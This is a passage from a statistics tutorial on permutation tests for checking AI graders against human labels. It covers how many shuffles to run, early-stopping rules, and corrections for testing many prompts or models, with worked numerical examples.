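where the brackets mean rounding down. At the 5% level this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. The excess looks harmless for 1,000 shuffles, but $b/B$ can also be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero is significant at any level. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them. A full count could never produce a zero, because the real arrangement always matches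 itself.

Hemerik and Goeman explain how permutation tests differ from ordinary simulation, in which a computer generates new data from a known distribution. The shuffled data sets all come from the same real data, so they are not independent of each other. The ranking argument still works because the permitted reorderings form a group.

When few arrangements exist, the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too large, because random shuffles sometimes reproduce the real arrangement. Phipson and Smyth calculated exact p-values for 100 shuffles of two groups of five, which have 252 possible arrangements. With no hits, the exact p-value is 0.0080 and the formula gives 0.0099. With five hits, the share of hits is 0.05, which looks significant, but the exact p-value is 0.057 and the formula gives 0.059. Their R function permp computes exact p-values. For a free shuffle of a dozen or more untied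 items, the difference is negligible.

### The case against counting the real statistic

Pesarin and Salmaso object to the formula. In *The Permutation Testing Approach* (2010), they define the p-value over all arrangements and treat random shuffles as a way to estimate it. The second edition of their textbook, *Permutation Tests for Complex Data* (2025), also treats sampling as estimation. Brainder's blog post *Biased, as it should be* summarizes two of their objections. First, if the null hypothesis is false, the real statistic comes from a different distribution than the shuffled ones, so it shouldn't be pooled with them. Second, if the null hypothesis is true, all arrangements are equally likely, so there is no reason to always include the real one.

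Their first point is correct, but it applies only when the null hypothesis is false, so it doesn't affect the false positive rate, and the cost of pooling is small. If the full-count p-value is $q$, the average of $(b+1)/(B+1)$ exceeds it by

$$\frac{1 + Bq}{B+1} - q = \frac{1-q}{B+1},$$

which is less than 0.001 with 999 shuffles.

A full count includes the real arrangement, so a sample should include it too. Leaving it out makes a falsely significant result more likely when the analyst runs fewer shuffles. With a single shuffle, $b/B$ would be zero half the time for a grader whose scores are unrelated to the labels. Brainder concludes that the upward bias from adding one to both $b$ and $B$ is necessary for this reason. The ratio $b/B$ is an unbiased and reasonable estimate of the full-count p-value, but the formula with the added ones is better for deciding whether a result is significant.

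### The smallest p-value and the random error

With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which can't exceed the significance level if any result is to be significant. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 shuffles, and running many tests at once requires stricter thresholds and far more shuffles. Extra shuffles can't make up for a lack of items. Four items have only 24 possible arrangements, so a million random shuffles will just repeat them.

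The second is that the p-value shouldn't change much when someone runs the test again. Since the number of hits is binomial, the standard deviation of the p-value is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{B}}.$$

| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value | Standard deviation if the full-count p-value is 0.05 | Range of 95% of runs | Standard deviation if the full-count p-value is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
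| 99 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.007 to 0.093 | 0.010 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.036 to 0.064 | 0.003 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.046 to 0.054 | 0.001 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 0.0007 | 0.049 to 0.051 | 0.0003 |

So 999 shuffles can produce a p-value of 0.001, but they can't reliably tell 0.045 from 0.055.

The 50 chatbot answers have a correlation of 0.25, with a one-sided p-value of 0.04. With 999 shuffles, the result is significant at the 5% level if at most 49 shuffles give a correlation of 0.25 or higher. The expected number is 40, with a standard deviation of about 6, so roughly 7% of runs are not significant. With 9,999 shuffles, virtually every run is significant.

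A test can also come out significant when the full-count p-value is not. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, calculate that if the full-count p-value is 0.06, a test with 1,000 shuffles is significant 7.8% of the time. The formula with the added ones doesn't prevent this, because it controls the false positive rate averaged over all the data sets an analyst might have collected, not the chance of a wrong verdict on one particular data set. An analyst who runs the test five times on this data set and keeps the lowest p-value has a 33% chance of finding significance. The analyst should therefore run the test once, with a fixed *seed* (the number that starts the random number generator), and report the seed so that others can reproduce the result.

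In a real example from Marozzi (2004), *Some Remarks About the Number of Permutations One Should Consider*, the number of shuffles affects whether the result is significant. The test compared lung damage scores for 16 smokers and nine nonsmokers, and using every possible permutation gave a p-value of 0.0088. Marozzi repeated the test with 23 different numbers of shuffles. The p-value was 0.008 with 500 shuffles, 0.011 with 1,000, 0.0095 with 2,000 and 0.0107 with 3,000. Marozzi comments that all of them suggest the same decision, which is true at the 5% level, but at the 1% level the result changes three times across these four p-values.

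Using few shuffles also reduces power somewhat, mainly at strict significance levels. In Marozzi's simulations with two groups of ten, increasing the shuffles from 100 to 10,000 raised power from 73.2% to 75.1% at the 5% level, and from 39.3% to 46.4% at the 1% level.

If the p-value from all possible shuffles is almost exactly 0.05, no practical number of random shuffles can settle which side of 0.05 it falls on. But we learn nothing useful about a grader from the difference between 0.0499 and 0.0501, so resolving it isn't worth a day of computing.

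### Why more shuffles can lower the power

More shuffles usually give a permutation test more power, but the increase isn't steady. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that power rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the number of shuffles grows.

The cause is that hits come in whole numbers. The result is significant if $(b+1)/(B+1) \le \alpha$, which is the same as $b \le k$ with

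$$k = \lfloor (B+1)\alpha \rfloor - 1.$$

At the 5% level, $k$ is 0 for 19 shuffles and remains 0 up to 38. In that range each extra shuffle is one more opportunity for a hit, and a single hit makes the result nonsignificant. At 39 shuffles the cutoff rises to 1 and the power jumps. Suppose the full-count p-value is 0.01, so the result should be significant. The chance that the sampled test agrees is as follows:

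| Shuffles | Most hits allowed | Chance of significance |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 83% |
| 38 | 0 | 68% |
| 39 | 1 | 94% |
| 58 | 1 | 89% |
| 59 | 2 | 98% |

Doubling the number of shuffles from 19 to 38 lowers the test's power by 15 percentage points, and adding one more shuffle raises it by 26. With 38 shuffles, the test's false positive rate is 1/39, or 2.6%, rather than the intended 5%.

The peaks are where $(B+1)\alpha$ is a whole number, and at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels there are no others. This is why statisticians often use 99, 999 or 9,999 shuffles instead of round numbers. Cha and colleagues confirmed the pattern by simulating four common tests, including a test of independence on 50 pairs, with every number of shuffles from 1 to 500.

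The drops get smaller as $B$ grows. When one more shuffle leaves the cutoff unchanged, the power falls by at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(B+1)}}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

At the 5% level, running 1,000 shuffles instead of 999 lowers power by at most 0.0126 × 0.229, or about 0.3 percentage points. The actual loss is usually much smaller, because the bound assumes that every data set the analyst might collect has a full-count p-value right at the threshold.

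At stricter significance levels, the cutoff stays the same over a wider range of shuffle counts. At the 0.001 level, from 999 to 1,998 shuffles, the result is significant only if no shuffle gives a correlation at least as extreme as the observed one. Adding shuffles within this range therefore makes significance less likely. If the p-value from all possible shuffles is 0.0003, the result is significant in 74% of runs with 999 shuffles but only 64% with 1,500.

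Cha and colleagues also compared the sampled test with a full count in an example where the success rates are 16% in one group and 0% in the other. With 15 people per group, the full count has 20.9% power, and the sampled test has less for any number of shuffles. The sampled test's power levels off only at about a million shuffles, because four successes give a full-count p-value of 0.0498, just under the 0.05 threshold. With 25 people per group, the full count has 37.1% power, and the sampled test can have more with a moderate number of shuffles. This isn't a reason to use fewer shuffles, because the extra power comes from runs in which random error pushes the p-value for four successes, now 0.0549, below 0.05.

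The paper's practical advice is to choose $B$ before running the test, and to make $(B+1)\alpha$ a whole number.

### Stopping early

If the first 20 of 999 planned shuffles contain ten hits, there is little point in running the rest. But stopping as soon as the ordinary p-value looks good, for example after 30 shuffles without a hit, raises the false positive rate. Suppose an analyst checks after 19 shuffles and again after 39, and claims significance if the p-value is 0.05 or less at either point. The first check gives a false positive 5% of the time. The second adds the cases where exactly one of the 39 shuffles is a hit (probability 1/40) and that hit is among the first 19 (probability 19/39). The total is 6.2%, and each further check increases it.

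Julian Besag and Peter Clifford published a valid stopping rule in 1991:

1. Choose a number of hits $h$ and a maximum number of shuffles $B$ in advance.
2. Shuffle until there have been $h$ hits or $B$ shuffles, whichever comes first.
3. If hit number $h$ comes at shuffle $\ell$, before the maximum, the p-value is $h/\ell$.
4. Otherwise, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$ as usual.

Suppose a test stops after $h = 10$ hits or $B = 199$ shuffles, whichever comes first, where a hit is a shuffle that gives a correlation at least as extreme as the observed one. If a grader's tenth hit comes at shuffle 23, the test stops there with a p-value of 10/23 = 0.43. If another grader has only three hits in 199 shuffles, its p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02.

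The p-value $h/\ell$ already includes the ones usually added to the numerator and denominator. For example, the tenth hit comes at shuffle 23 or later exactly when the first 22 shuffles contain at most nine hits, which has probability (9+1)/(22+1) = 10/23 under the null hypothesis.

With these settings, stopping early always gives a p-value above 0.05, and finishing with fewer than ten hits always gives 0.05 or less, so the rule gives the same result at the 5% level as running all 199 shuffles. For a grader whose scores are unrelated to the labels, the rule needs about 39 shuffles on average, or about 200 with $h = 50$ and $B = 999$. It doesn't reduce the number of shuffles for a good grader, because it never stops early when there are few hits.

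The betting method of Fischer and Ramdas can stop early in both directions. It treats the test as a game in which a gambler bets on whether the next shuffle will be a hit:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before shuffle $t$, the gambler chooses two multipliers, $M_1$ for a hit and $M_0$ for no hit. If there have been $L$ hits so far, the null hypothesis gives a hit a probability of $(L+1)/(t+1)$. The multipliers must make the bet fair under that hypothesis:

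$$M_1\,\frac{L+1}{t+1} + M_0\,\frac{t-L}{t+1} = 1.$$

3. After the shuffle, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by $M_1$ or $M_0$.
4. The result is significant as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level.

If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The analyst can therefore check the wealth after every shuffle, stop at any time and continue later.

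The simplest strategy bets all its wealth on "no hit" at every shuffle. The multipliers are 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, so the wealth is 20 after 19 shuffles without a hit. But a single hit reduces the wealth to zero, and if the full-count p-value is 0.01, a hit occurs within the first 19 shuffles in 17% of runs.

A more careful strategy spreads the bets over a range of possible p-values from 0 to $c$, where $c$ is slightly below $\alpha$. After $T$ shuffles with $L$ hits, the wealth is

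$$W = \frac{P(X > L)}{c},$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in $T+1$ trials that each succeed with probability $c$. With $c = 0.04$ and no hits, 39 shuffles are enough, because $(1 - 0.96^{40})/0.04 = 20.1$. With one hit the test needs 73 shuffles. If $c$ is closer to 0.05, the test can detect weaker results but takes longer. With $c = 0.049$ it needs at least 77 shuffles.

Fischer and Ramdas also suggest stopping when the wealth falls below $\alpha$. Taken literally, this rule can stop the test too early. If the first shuffle is a hit, the wealth drops to $c$, here 0.04, and the test ends. The test would miss a result with a full-count p-value of 0.03 this way in 3% of runs. Requiring a minimum number of shuffles before applying the rule would avoid most of these losses.

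They tried the method on a medical trial with 18 successes among 32 treated patients and 5 among 21 controls, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.026. They ran each method 1,000 times, without the rule for giving up:

| Method | Average number of shuffles | Runs that missed significance |
|---|---|---|
| Besag and Clifford, $h = 10$, at most 200 shuffles | 200 | 3 |
| Betting on a range of p-values | 147 | 0 |
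| Betting on a single small p-value | 85 | 0 |

The saving is larger when the evidence is stronger and smaller at the 1% level.

The drawback is that the method determines whether a result is significant but doesn't give a useful p-value. Stoepker and Castro show that as the shuffles continue, its p-value settles near the significance level or near 1. A result with a p-value of 0.0001 from the full number of shuffles can therefore look the same as one with 0.03. They recommend reporting only whether the result is significant and the number of shuffles.

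One alternative computes an upper limit for the full-count p-value after each shuffle. The analyst can stop or resume at any time, and the chance that the reported value is ever too low is at most 1 in 100,000. This protection requires more shuffles. On data from 20 plants with a full-count p-value of 0.024, the method needed 1,821 shuffles on average to reach significance at the 5% level. The betting method, with the rule for giving up, needed 167 but missed significance in 1.7% of runs.

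Early stopping is unnecessary for an ordinary correlation. Shuffling reuses the stored model scores, so it requires no new model calls, and 9,999 shuffles of 200 items take about a second. Early stopping is useful when each shuffle is slow, for example when the analyst has to refit a regression or rebuild a large similarity matrix every time.

### Recommended numbers

Marozzi recommends 5,000 shuffles for a test at the 5% level and 10,000 at the 1% level. Computers are now fast enough that 9,999 is a sensible default for both.

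| Situation | Number of shuffles |
|---|---|
| Up to about 10 items, or few distinct arrangements because of ties or restrictions | All arrangements |
| Quick check during development | 999 |
| Published result at the 5% or 1% level | 9,999 |
| p-value close to the threshold after 9,999 shuffles | 99,999 |
| Simulation to plan the size of a study, at the 5% level | 999 for each simulated data set |
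| Slow statistic, p-value needed | Besag and Clifford's rule with $h = 50$ and at most 999 shuffles |
| Slow statistic, only a verdict needed | Betting method |

The analyst should decide in advance which p-values count as close to the threshold, for example any between 0.04 and 0.06. The result of the second run then replaces the first, whether or not it is significant.

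## Testing many models, prompts or questions at once

The test described so far compares one column of model scores with one column of human labels, but developers try several models and many prompts (the instructions a model gets before it grades), or check one grader on several questions. Each extra test raises the chance that at least one result will be significant by luck, and developers tend to keep the best result.

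### The best of 20 prompts

Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts, has a model grade the same 50 answers with each, and computes each prompt's correlation with the human labels. The best prompt reaches $r = 0.30$. Tested on its own, this correlation has a one-sided p-value of 0.017.

But the developer didn't single out this prompt before seeing the results. If the scores from all 20 prompts are unrelated to the labels and to each other, the probability that at least one prompt reaches 0.30 is

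$$1 - (1 - 0.017)^{20} = 0.29.$$

The chance of being misled grows quickly with the number of prompts:

| Useless prompts tried | Chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level | Chance that the best one reaches r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 8% |
| 20 | 64% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% |

In half of all searches through 20 useless prompts, the best one has a correlation of 0.26 or more.

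### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Two error rates are commonly used for a set of tests. The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the set. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, where the share is zero if no results are significant.

Suppose a developer tests six prompts and gets one-sided permutation p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.034, 0.040 and 0.300. Without correction, five are significant at the 5% level.

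The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six prompts, the limit is 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and only prompt A passes. Each useless prompt passes with probability at most 0.0083, so the probability that at least one of six useless prompts passes is at most 6 × 0.0083 = 0.05. This is true however the prompts are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

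*Holm's procedure* first compares the smallest p-value with the same limit, 0.05/6, then relaxes the limit after each success. The second-smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/5, the third at most 0.05/4, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit, and that result and all the remaining ones are nonsignificant. Here A, B and C are significant, and the procedure stops at D.

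To see why the looser limits are safe, suppose that four of the six prompts are useless. The procedure reaches the first useless prompt in third place at the latest, where the limit is 0.05/4. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the four to have a p-value of 0.05/4 or less, which has a probability of at most 4 × 0.05/4 = 0.05. Like Bonferroni's correction, Holm's procedure needs no assumption about how the p-values depend on each other (*Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*). It accepts every prompt that Bonferroni's correction accepts and sometimes more, so it is nearly always the better choice.

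The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$. The results at ranks 1 to $k$ are all significant.

| Prompt | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
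| C | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.040 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant | | A | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E |

Prompt D narrowly misses its limit but is still significant because E, which ranks below it, meets its limit. The resulting cutoff is a p-value of 0.04. If all six prompts were useless, on average 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 of them would have a p-value at or below it. Five prompts did, so the estimated share of false positives is at most 0.24/5 = 4.8%.

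The guarantee for this procedure requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a specific sense (Fischer, Barry and Ramdas, 2024, *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*). One-sided tests of prompts that give similar scores will usually come close enough to meeting this condition. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence, but it divides the limits by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 2.45 for six tests, and it accepts only A on this list.

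The choice between the two error rates depends on how the results will be used. A developer replacing human graders with one of these prompts should control the familywise error rate, since a single false positive could be the prompt that goes into use. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first screening of 200 prompts, where the prompts that pass go on to a larger test and a few false positives among them do little harm. Fischer and colleagues make the same distinction between exploratory and validation studies.

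A significant result from a Benjamini–Hochberg list is weaker evidence when taken out of the list. Suppose 19 of 20 prompts have tiny p-values and the last has 0.045. The last prompt passes because its limit is 20 × 0.05/20 = 0.05, the same as if it were the only prompt tested. Familywise control limits the chance of a false positive for each individual result. If every prompt is useless, the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate, because any significant result then makes the share of false positives 100%.

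### Corrections and the number of shuffles

When correcting for many tests, each test needs enough shuffles for its p-value to reach the corrected limit. With 65 tests at the 5% level, Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/65 ≈ 0.00077. The smallest possible p-value from $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$, so each test needs at least 1,299 shuffles before any result can pass. With the popular 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so even a perfect correlation fails. Holm's procedure fails too because it starts from the same limit.

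Even 1,299 shuffles are too few in practice, because the result is nonsignificant if just one shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. If the p-value from all possible shuffles is 0.0003, this happens in about 32% of runs. With 12,999 shuffles, the result stays significant with up to nine such correlations, and less than 1% of runs are nonsignificant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer shuffles when many tests show an effect. With 999 shuffles and 65 tests, two p-values at the minimum of 0.001 are enough for significance, because the limit for the second rank is 0.0015. Fischer and colleagues discuss a brain imaging study with more than 150,000 tests, 1,000 shuffles for each and a false discovery rate of 1%. In that study, 62.8% of the tests were significant, so 1,000 shuffles were enough. But if fewer than about 10% of the tests had shown an effect, none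 could have been significant, however strong the effects.

### The maximum-statistic method

Bonferroni and Holm guard against the worst possible dependence between tests. Twenty prompts for the same model usually give similar scores, so they offer fewer than 20 separate chances for luck. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a way to measure how many with the shuffles themselves:

1. Compute the correlation between each prompt's scores and the human labels.
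2. Shuffle the human labels once, and use the same new order for all prompts.
3. Compute all the correlations again and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Compare each prompt's real correlation with the list of largest correlations. With $B$ shuffles, the *adjusted p-value* of prompt $j$ is

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles whose largest correlation is at least } r_j}{B+1}.$$

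A two-sided test uses absolute values, as in the formula in *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures*. The analyst compares the adjusted p-values directly with 0.05, so the usual 9,999 shuffles are enough for 20 or 2,000 prompts.

Suppose people rank five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, one prompt ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 ($\rho = 0.9$), and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 ($\rho = 0.8$). Of the 120 possible orders of the human labels, five give the first prompt a correlation of at least 0.9, and five do so for the second prompt. Two orders do so for both, so at least one prompt reaches 0.9 in 8 of the 120 orders. The first prompt's adjusted p-value is therefore 8/120 = 0.067, compared with 10/120 = 0.083 under Bonferroni's correction. If the two prompts had given identical rankings, the same five orders would count for both, and the adjusted p-value would be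 5/120 = 0.042.

The gain depends on how similar the prompts are, and the shuffles reproduce that similarity exactly. Let $b_{ij}$ be the score of item $i$ under prompt $j$ minus that prompt's average, let $S_j$ be the sum of products for prompt $j$ after a shuffle, and let $A$ again be the sum of the squared labels $a_i^2$. The calculation that gave the variance of a shuffled correlation also gives

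$$E(S_j S_k) = \frac{A}{n-1}\sum_i b_{ij}\,b_{ik}.$$

Divide by the standard deviations of $S_j$ and $S_k$, and the result is Pearson's correlation between the two prompts' scores. So if two prompts have scores that correlate at 0.9, their luck also correlates at 0.9. For 20 prompts and 50 answers, a normal approximation gives:

| Correlation between any two prompts' scores | Adjusted p-value of r = 0.30 | Smallest significant r at the 5% level |
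|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.24 |

Bonferroni's adjusted p-value is 20 × 0.017 = 0.34 in every row.

*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) gives an extreme case in which the tests fall into blocks of identical copies. With 100 prompts in 10 such blocks, the correct threshold for a single p-value is about 0.05/10, ten times looser than Bonferroni's 0.05/100. The paper also proves that no method with a single threshold for all tests can do noticeably better than the Westfall–Young procedure as the number of tests grows, if the blocks are small and few tests have real effects.

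The best version of the method tests the prompts in order, starting with the strongest correlation. The analyst compares that correlation with the permutation distribution of the maximum over all prompts. If the result is significant, the analyst drops that prompt and compares the runner-up with the maximum over the rest, continuing until a result is not significant. This improves on the basic method in the way that Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni's, and *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* describes it as uniformly more powerful. *Integration Analysis of Three Omics Data Using Penalized Regression Methods* spells out the algorithm for gene data, but it divides the number of permutations that match or exceed the observed value by $B$, without adding one to both numbers, so it can report an adjusted p-value of zero.

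#### The condition for the guarantee

Shuffling the labels removes any real relationship between the labels and the scores from every prompt, including the good ones. The method clearly limits the familywise error rate when all the prompts are useless, a property called *weak control*. An analyst normally wants *strong control*, meaning that the limit also holds for the useless prompts when others are good.

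A sufficient condition for this is *subset pivotality*, which here means that the p-values of the useless prompts have the same joint distribution whether or not the other prompts are good. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* notes that the literature doesn't consider this condition very restrictive. Meinshausen and colleagues show that it holds in their model when each p-value depends only on the labels and one column of scores, and they give Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients as examples.

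Subset pivotality can fail when the tests share more than the labels. Testing every pair in a panel of nine judges for correlated errors takes 36 tests. If the errors of judges 2 and 3 are correlated, the chance correlations between judges 1 and 2 and between judges 1 and 3 tend to be large together. Shuffling each judge's errors separately destroys the relationship between judges 2 and 3, so the largest shuffled correlation has the wrong distribution. Romano and Wolf's step-by-step methods replace subset pivotality with the requirement that the cutoff never rises as hypotheses are removed.

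The method also has the same weakness as the ordinary shuffle when scores and labels are uncorrelated but dependent. With 20 of the random-sign graders from the earlier example and many items, the maximum-statistic method finds at least one significant positive correlation about 66% of the time. Using the studentized correlation in steps 1 and 3 fixes this in large samples.

#### Tests with different numbers of items

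Comparing every correlation with the maximum shuffled correlation is only fair if all the correlations have about the same null distribution. Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.15 with human labels on 1,000 coding answers, and you also test the grader on 50 poems. For the coding answers, 0.15 is nearly five standard deviations of the shuffled correlation from zero. But the shuffled correlation for the poems exceeds 0.15 about 15% of the time, so the adjusted p-value for the coding answers is at least about 0.15.

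The simplest fix is to multiply each correlation by $\sqrt{n-1}$ before taking the maximum, where $n$ is the number of items in that test. All the shuffled values then have a standard deviation of 1, and the coding result has the smallest p-value possible with 9,999 shuffles. The analyst also needs to shuffle sets with different items separately, then take the maximum across them.

If the null distributions also differ in shape, for example because one question has rare labels and another has grades spread over the whole scale, the analyst can first convert each statistic to its own p-value, then record the smallest p-value in each shuffle. The same shuffles work for both steps. Winkler and colleagues warn that this can reduce power a lot because permutation p-values come in steps. With 999 shuffles, for instance, each test reaches the minimum p-value of 0.001 in one of the 1,000 arrangements,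 counting the original order. With 65 independent tests, at least one test reaches its minimum in about 6% of the arrangements, so no adjusted p-value can be below 0.06.

### Repeating the selection in every shuffle

Developers may use human labels to choose the best prompt, set the cutoff above which an answer counts as good, choose which features of an answer to include, or train a judge. If the final test uses the same labels, such choices have already been fitted to some of the labels' noise.

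Suppose a model grades answers from 1 to 5, with all grades equally common, and people label each answer good or bad. There are four possible cutoffs for converting the grades to good or bad. If the grades are unrelated to the labels and the developer keeps the cutoff that works best, a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 14% of the time in large samples.

Training a judge on the labels used to test it is a much worse problem. Suppose a developer scores answers with a weighted sum of ten features and fits the weights by regression on 50 human labels. If the features are pure noise, the squared correlation between the fitted scores and those labels still averages 10/49 = 0.20, so the correlation is about 0.45. If the developer then shuffles the labels without refitting the weights, the permutation test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.001.

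The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure after each shuffle. The computer picks the best prompt, searches for the best cutoff or fits the weights again before computing the correlation. With the ten noise features, the null distribution is then centred near 0.45 and the real result looks ordinary. This is valid because the counting argument for false positives applies to any statistic, including a correlation computed after making these choices. When the only choice is between prompts, this procedure is the maximum-statistic method.

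Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, recommend the same approach for choices between statistical analyses. Their example is a study that tested many foods and reported a link between eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy and having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes and repeated all the tests, at least one p-value that small turned up about 28% of the time, about as often as in 96 independent tests. Mandl and colleagues point out that Bonferroni's correction would be too strict for choices between analyses, because different analyses of the same data usually give closely related results.

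A computer can't repeat a person's judgment for each shuffle of the labels. If the developer rewrote the prompt eight times, each time after reading the grades that were wrong, the only valid test uses *fresh items*, which are labelled answers that played no part in any choice. If the original items were clustered, the fresh ones should also come from different sources. Because the prompt is then fixed, the analyst only has to shuffle the labels of the fresh items, and the correlation on them isn't inflated by the selection. The correlation of 0.30 for the best of 20 prompts tends to be too high even if the prompt is good, since it ranked first partly by luck.

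Setting aside fresh items for the test reduces power when they come out of a small pool. Suppose a developer has 50 labelled answers and 20 prompts. One prompt's scores have a true correlation of 0.3 with the labels, and the other prompts' scores are unrelated to the labels and to that prompt's scores. If the developer chooses a prompt on 25 answers and tests it on the other 25 with a one-sided test, they find and confirm the good prompt about 15% of the time. The maximum-statistic method on all 50 answers identifies it about 25% of the time. Both rates are low, and labelling more answers is a better solution.

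### What counts as one family of tests

Every multiple-testing correction applies to a *family*, the set of tests that share one error rate. Researchers have to choose the family by judgment, and their choice can determine whether a correlation is significant.

*PerfArena* states its families openly. It applies Holm's procedure separately to the three metrics of a competition (speed, energy use and memory use of the code that models write), to the 78 pairs of models on one metric, and to the four correlations of one analysis. One of these analyses asks whether models that write correct code more often also write more efficient code. It has a Spearman correlation for each of two competitions and two metrics, each computed from 13 models:

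| Competition | Metric | ρ | p-value | Significant without correction | Significant with one family per competition | Significant with one family of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLBGComp | Energy | 0.73 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CLBGComp | Speed | 0.59 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes | No |
| LeetCodeComp | Speed | 0.59 | 0.04 | Yes | No | No |
| LeetCodeComp | Energy | 0.40 | 0.18 | No | No | No |

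The paper treats the four tests as one family, which is reasonable because they all bear on one question. Its conclusion that correctness is a poor predictor of speed is stronger than the data support. A correlation of 0.59 on 13 models is compatible with anything from almost no link to a very strong one, and the correction shows only that the evidence is inconclusive.

With 78 pairs, Holm's first limit is 0.05/78, so a permutation test for each pair would need at least 1,559 shuffles to reach it. *PerfArena* runs 1,000 shuffles for its overall tests. For the pairs, it estimates standard errors from 10,000 bootstrap samples and computes p-values from a normal distribution, so the number of samples does not set a minimum p-value.

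Its main result, that no other model significantly beats GPT-6 Astra on any metric in either competition, draws on six families of 78 pairs. Each family has a 5% error rate, so if all the models were equally good and the families independent, the probability of at least one false difference would be about 26%. But a stricter correction would make the main result easier to reach, because that result is an absence of significant differences. GPT-5.4 mini also counts as a tied leader in speed on CLBGComp, despite winning only 31% of its comparisons, because it solved just 24 of 70 tasks and the test can't distinguish it from the best model.

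Some researchers think that analysts shouldn't correct for multiple tests at all. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that corrections guard against false positives when every null hypothesis is true, which scientists rarely believe, and make real effects easier to miss. Corrections also seem to put thorough teams at a disadvantage. A correlation with a p-value of 0.03 is significant if a team tests one prompt, but not after correction if the team tests 20 and reports them all.

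This objection is convincing when the tests answer separate questions. If five companies each test their own grader and act only on their own result, one company's significance threshold need not depend on the other four tests. The objection fails when someone searches the results for the best one, because searching raises the chance of finding a high correlation by luck. A useful rule is to correct for all the tests that could have led to the same claim. For the claim "one of our prompts works", that means every prompt the team tried, including the ones it abandoned.

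A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose a team will say "our grader works in all five languages" only if all five correlations are significant at the 5% level. If the grader doesn't work in at least one language, the team can make the claim only if every such language gives a false positive, which has a probability of at most 5%. This rule has low power, because all five tests must be significant.

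Whichever tests are corrected together, the report should give the number of tests and all the uncorrected p-values, so that readers who would group the tests differently can apply their own correction.

### Stopping early across thousands of tests

Correcting for multiple tests can make the computation take a long time when each shuffle is slow. With $M$ tests and separate shuffles for each, Bonferroni's correction needs about $M^2/\alpha$ shuffles in total, which is 20 million for 1,000 tests at the 5% level. Ordinary early stopping saves shuffles only on tests that clearly won't be significant. Under Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg, the significance threshold for each test also isn't known in advance, because it depends on the other results.

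Fischer and colleagues solve this with a p-value that is valid at any moment. It builds on Besag and Clifford's rule of shuffling until there are $h$ hits. If there have been only $L$ hits after $t$ shuffles, the analyst assumes the worst, that every further shuffle will be a hit, and reports

$$p_t = \frac{h}{t + h - L}.$$

With $h = 10$ and no hits, the p-value is 0.10 after 90 shuffles, 0.05 after 190 and 0.01 after 990. Whenever a p-value falls, the analyst can rerun the correction on the current p-values, accept any result that passes, and stop shuffling for its test.

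Suppose there are 1,000 tests, the false discovery rate is 10%, and 100 of the tests never produce a hit. After 990 shuffles, these 100 tests each have a p-value of 0.01, which is exactly the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for rank 100. Every test needs at most 999 shuffles, while the standard method needs at least 9,999 per test. This maximum depends on the share of strong results, not on the number of tests, so a million tests with the same share would also need at most about 1,000 shuffles each.

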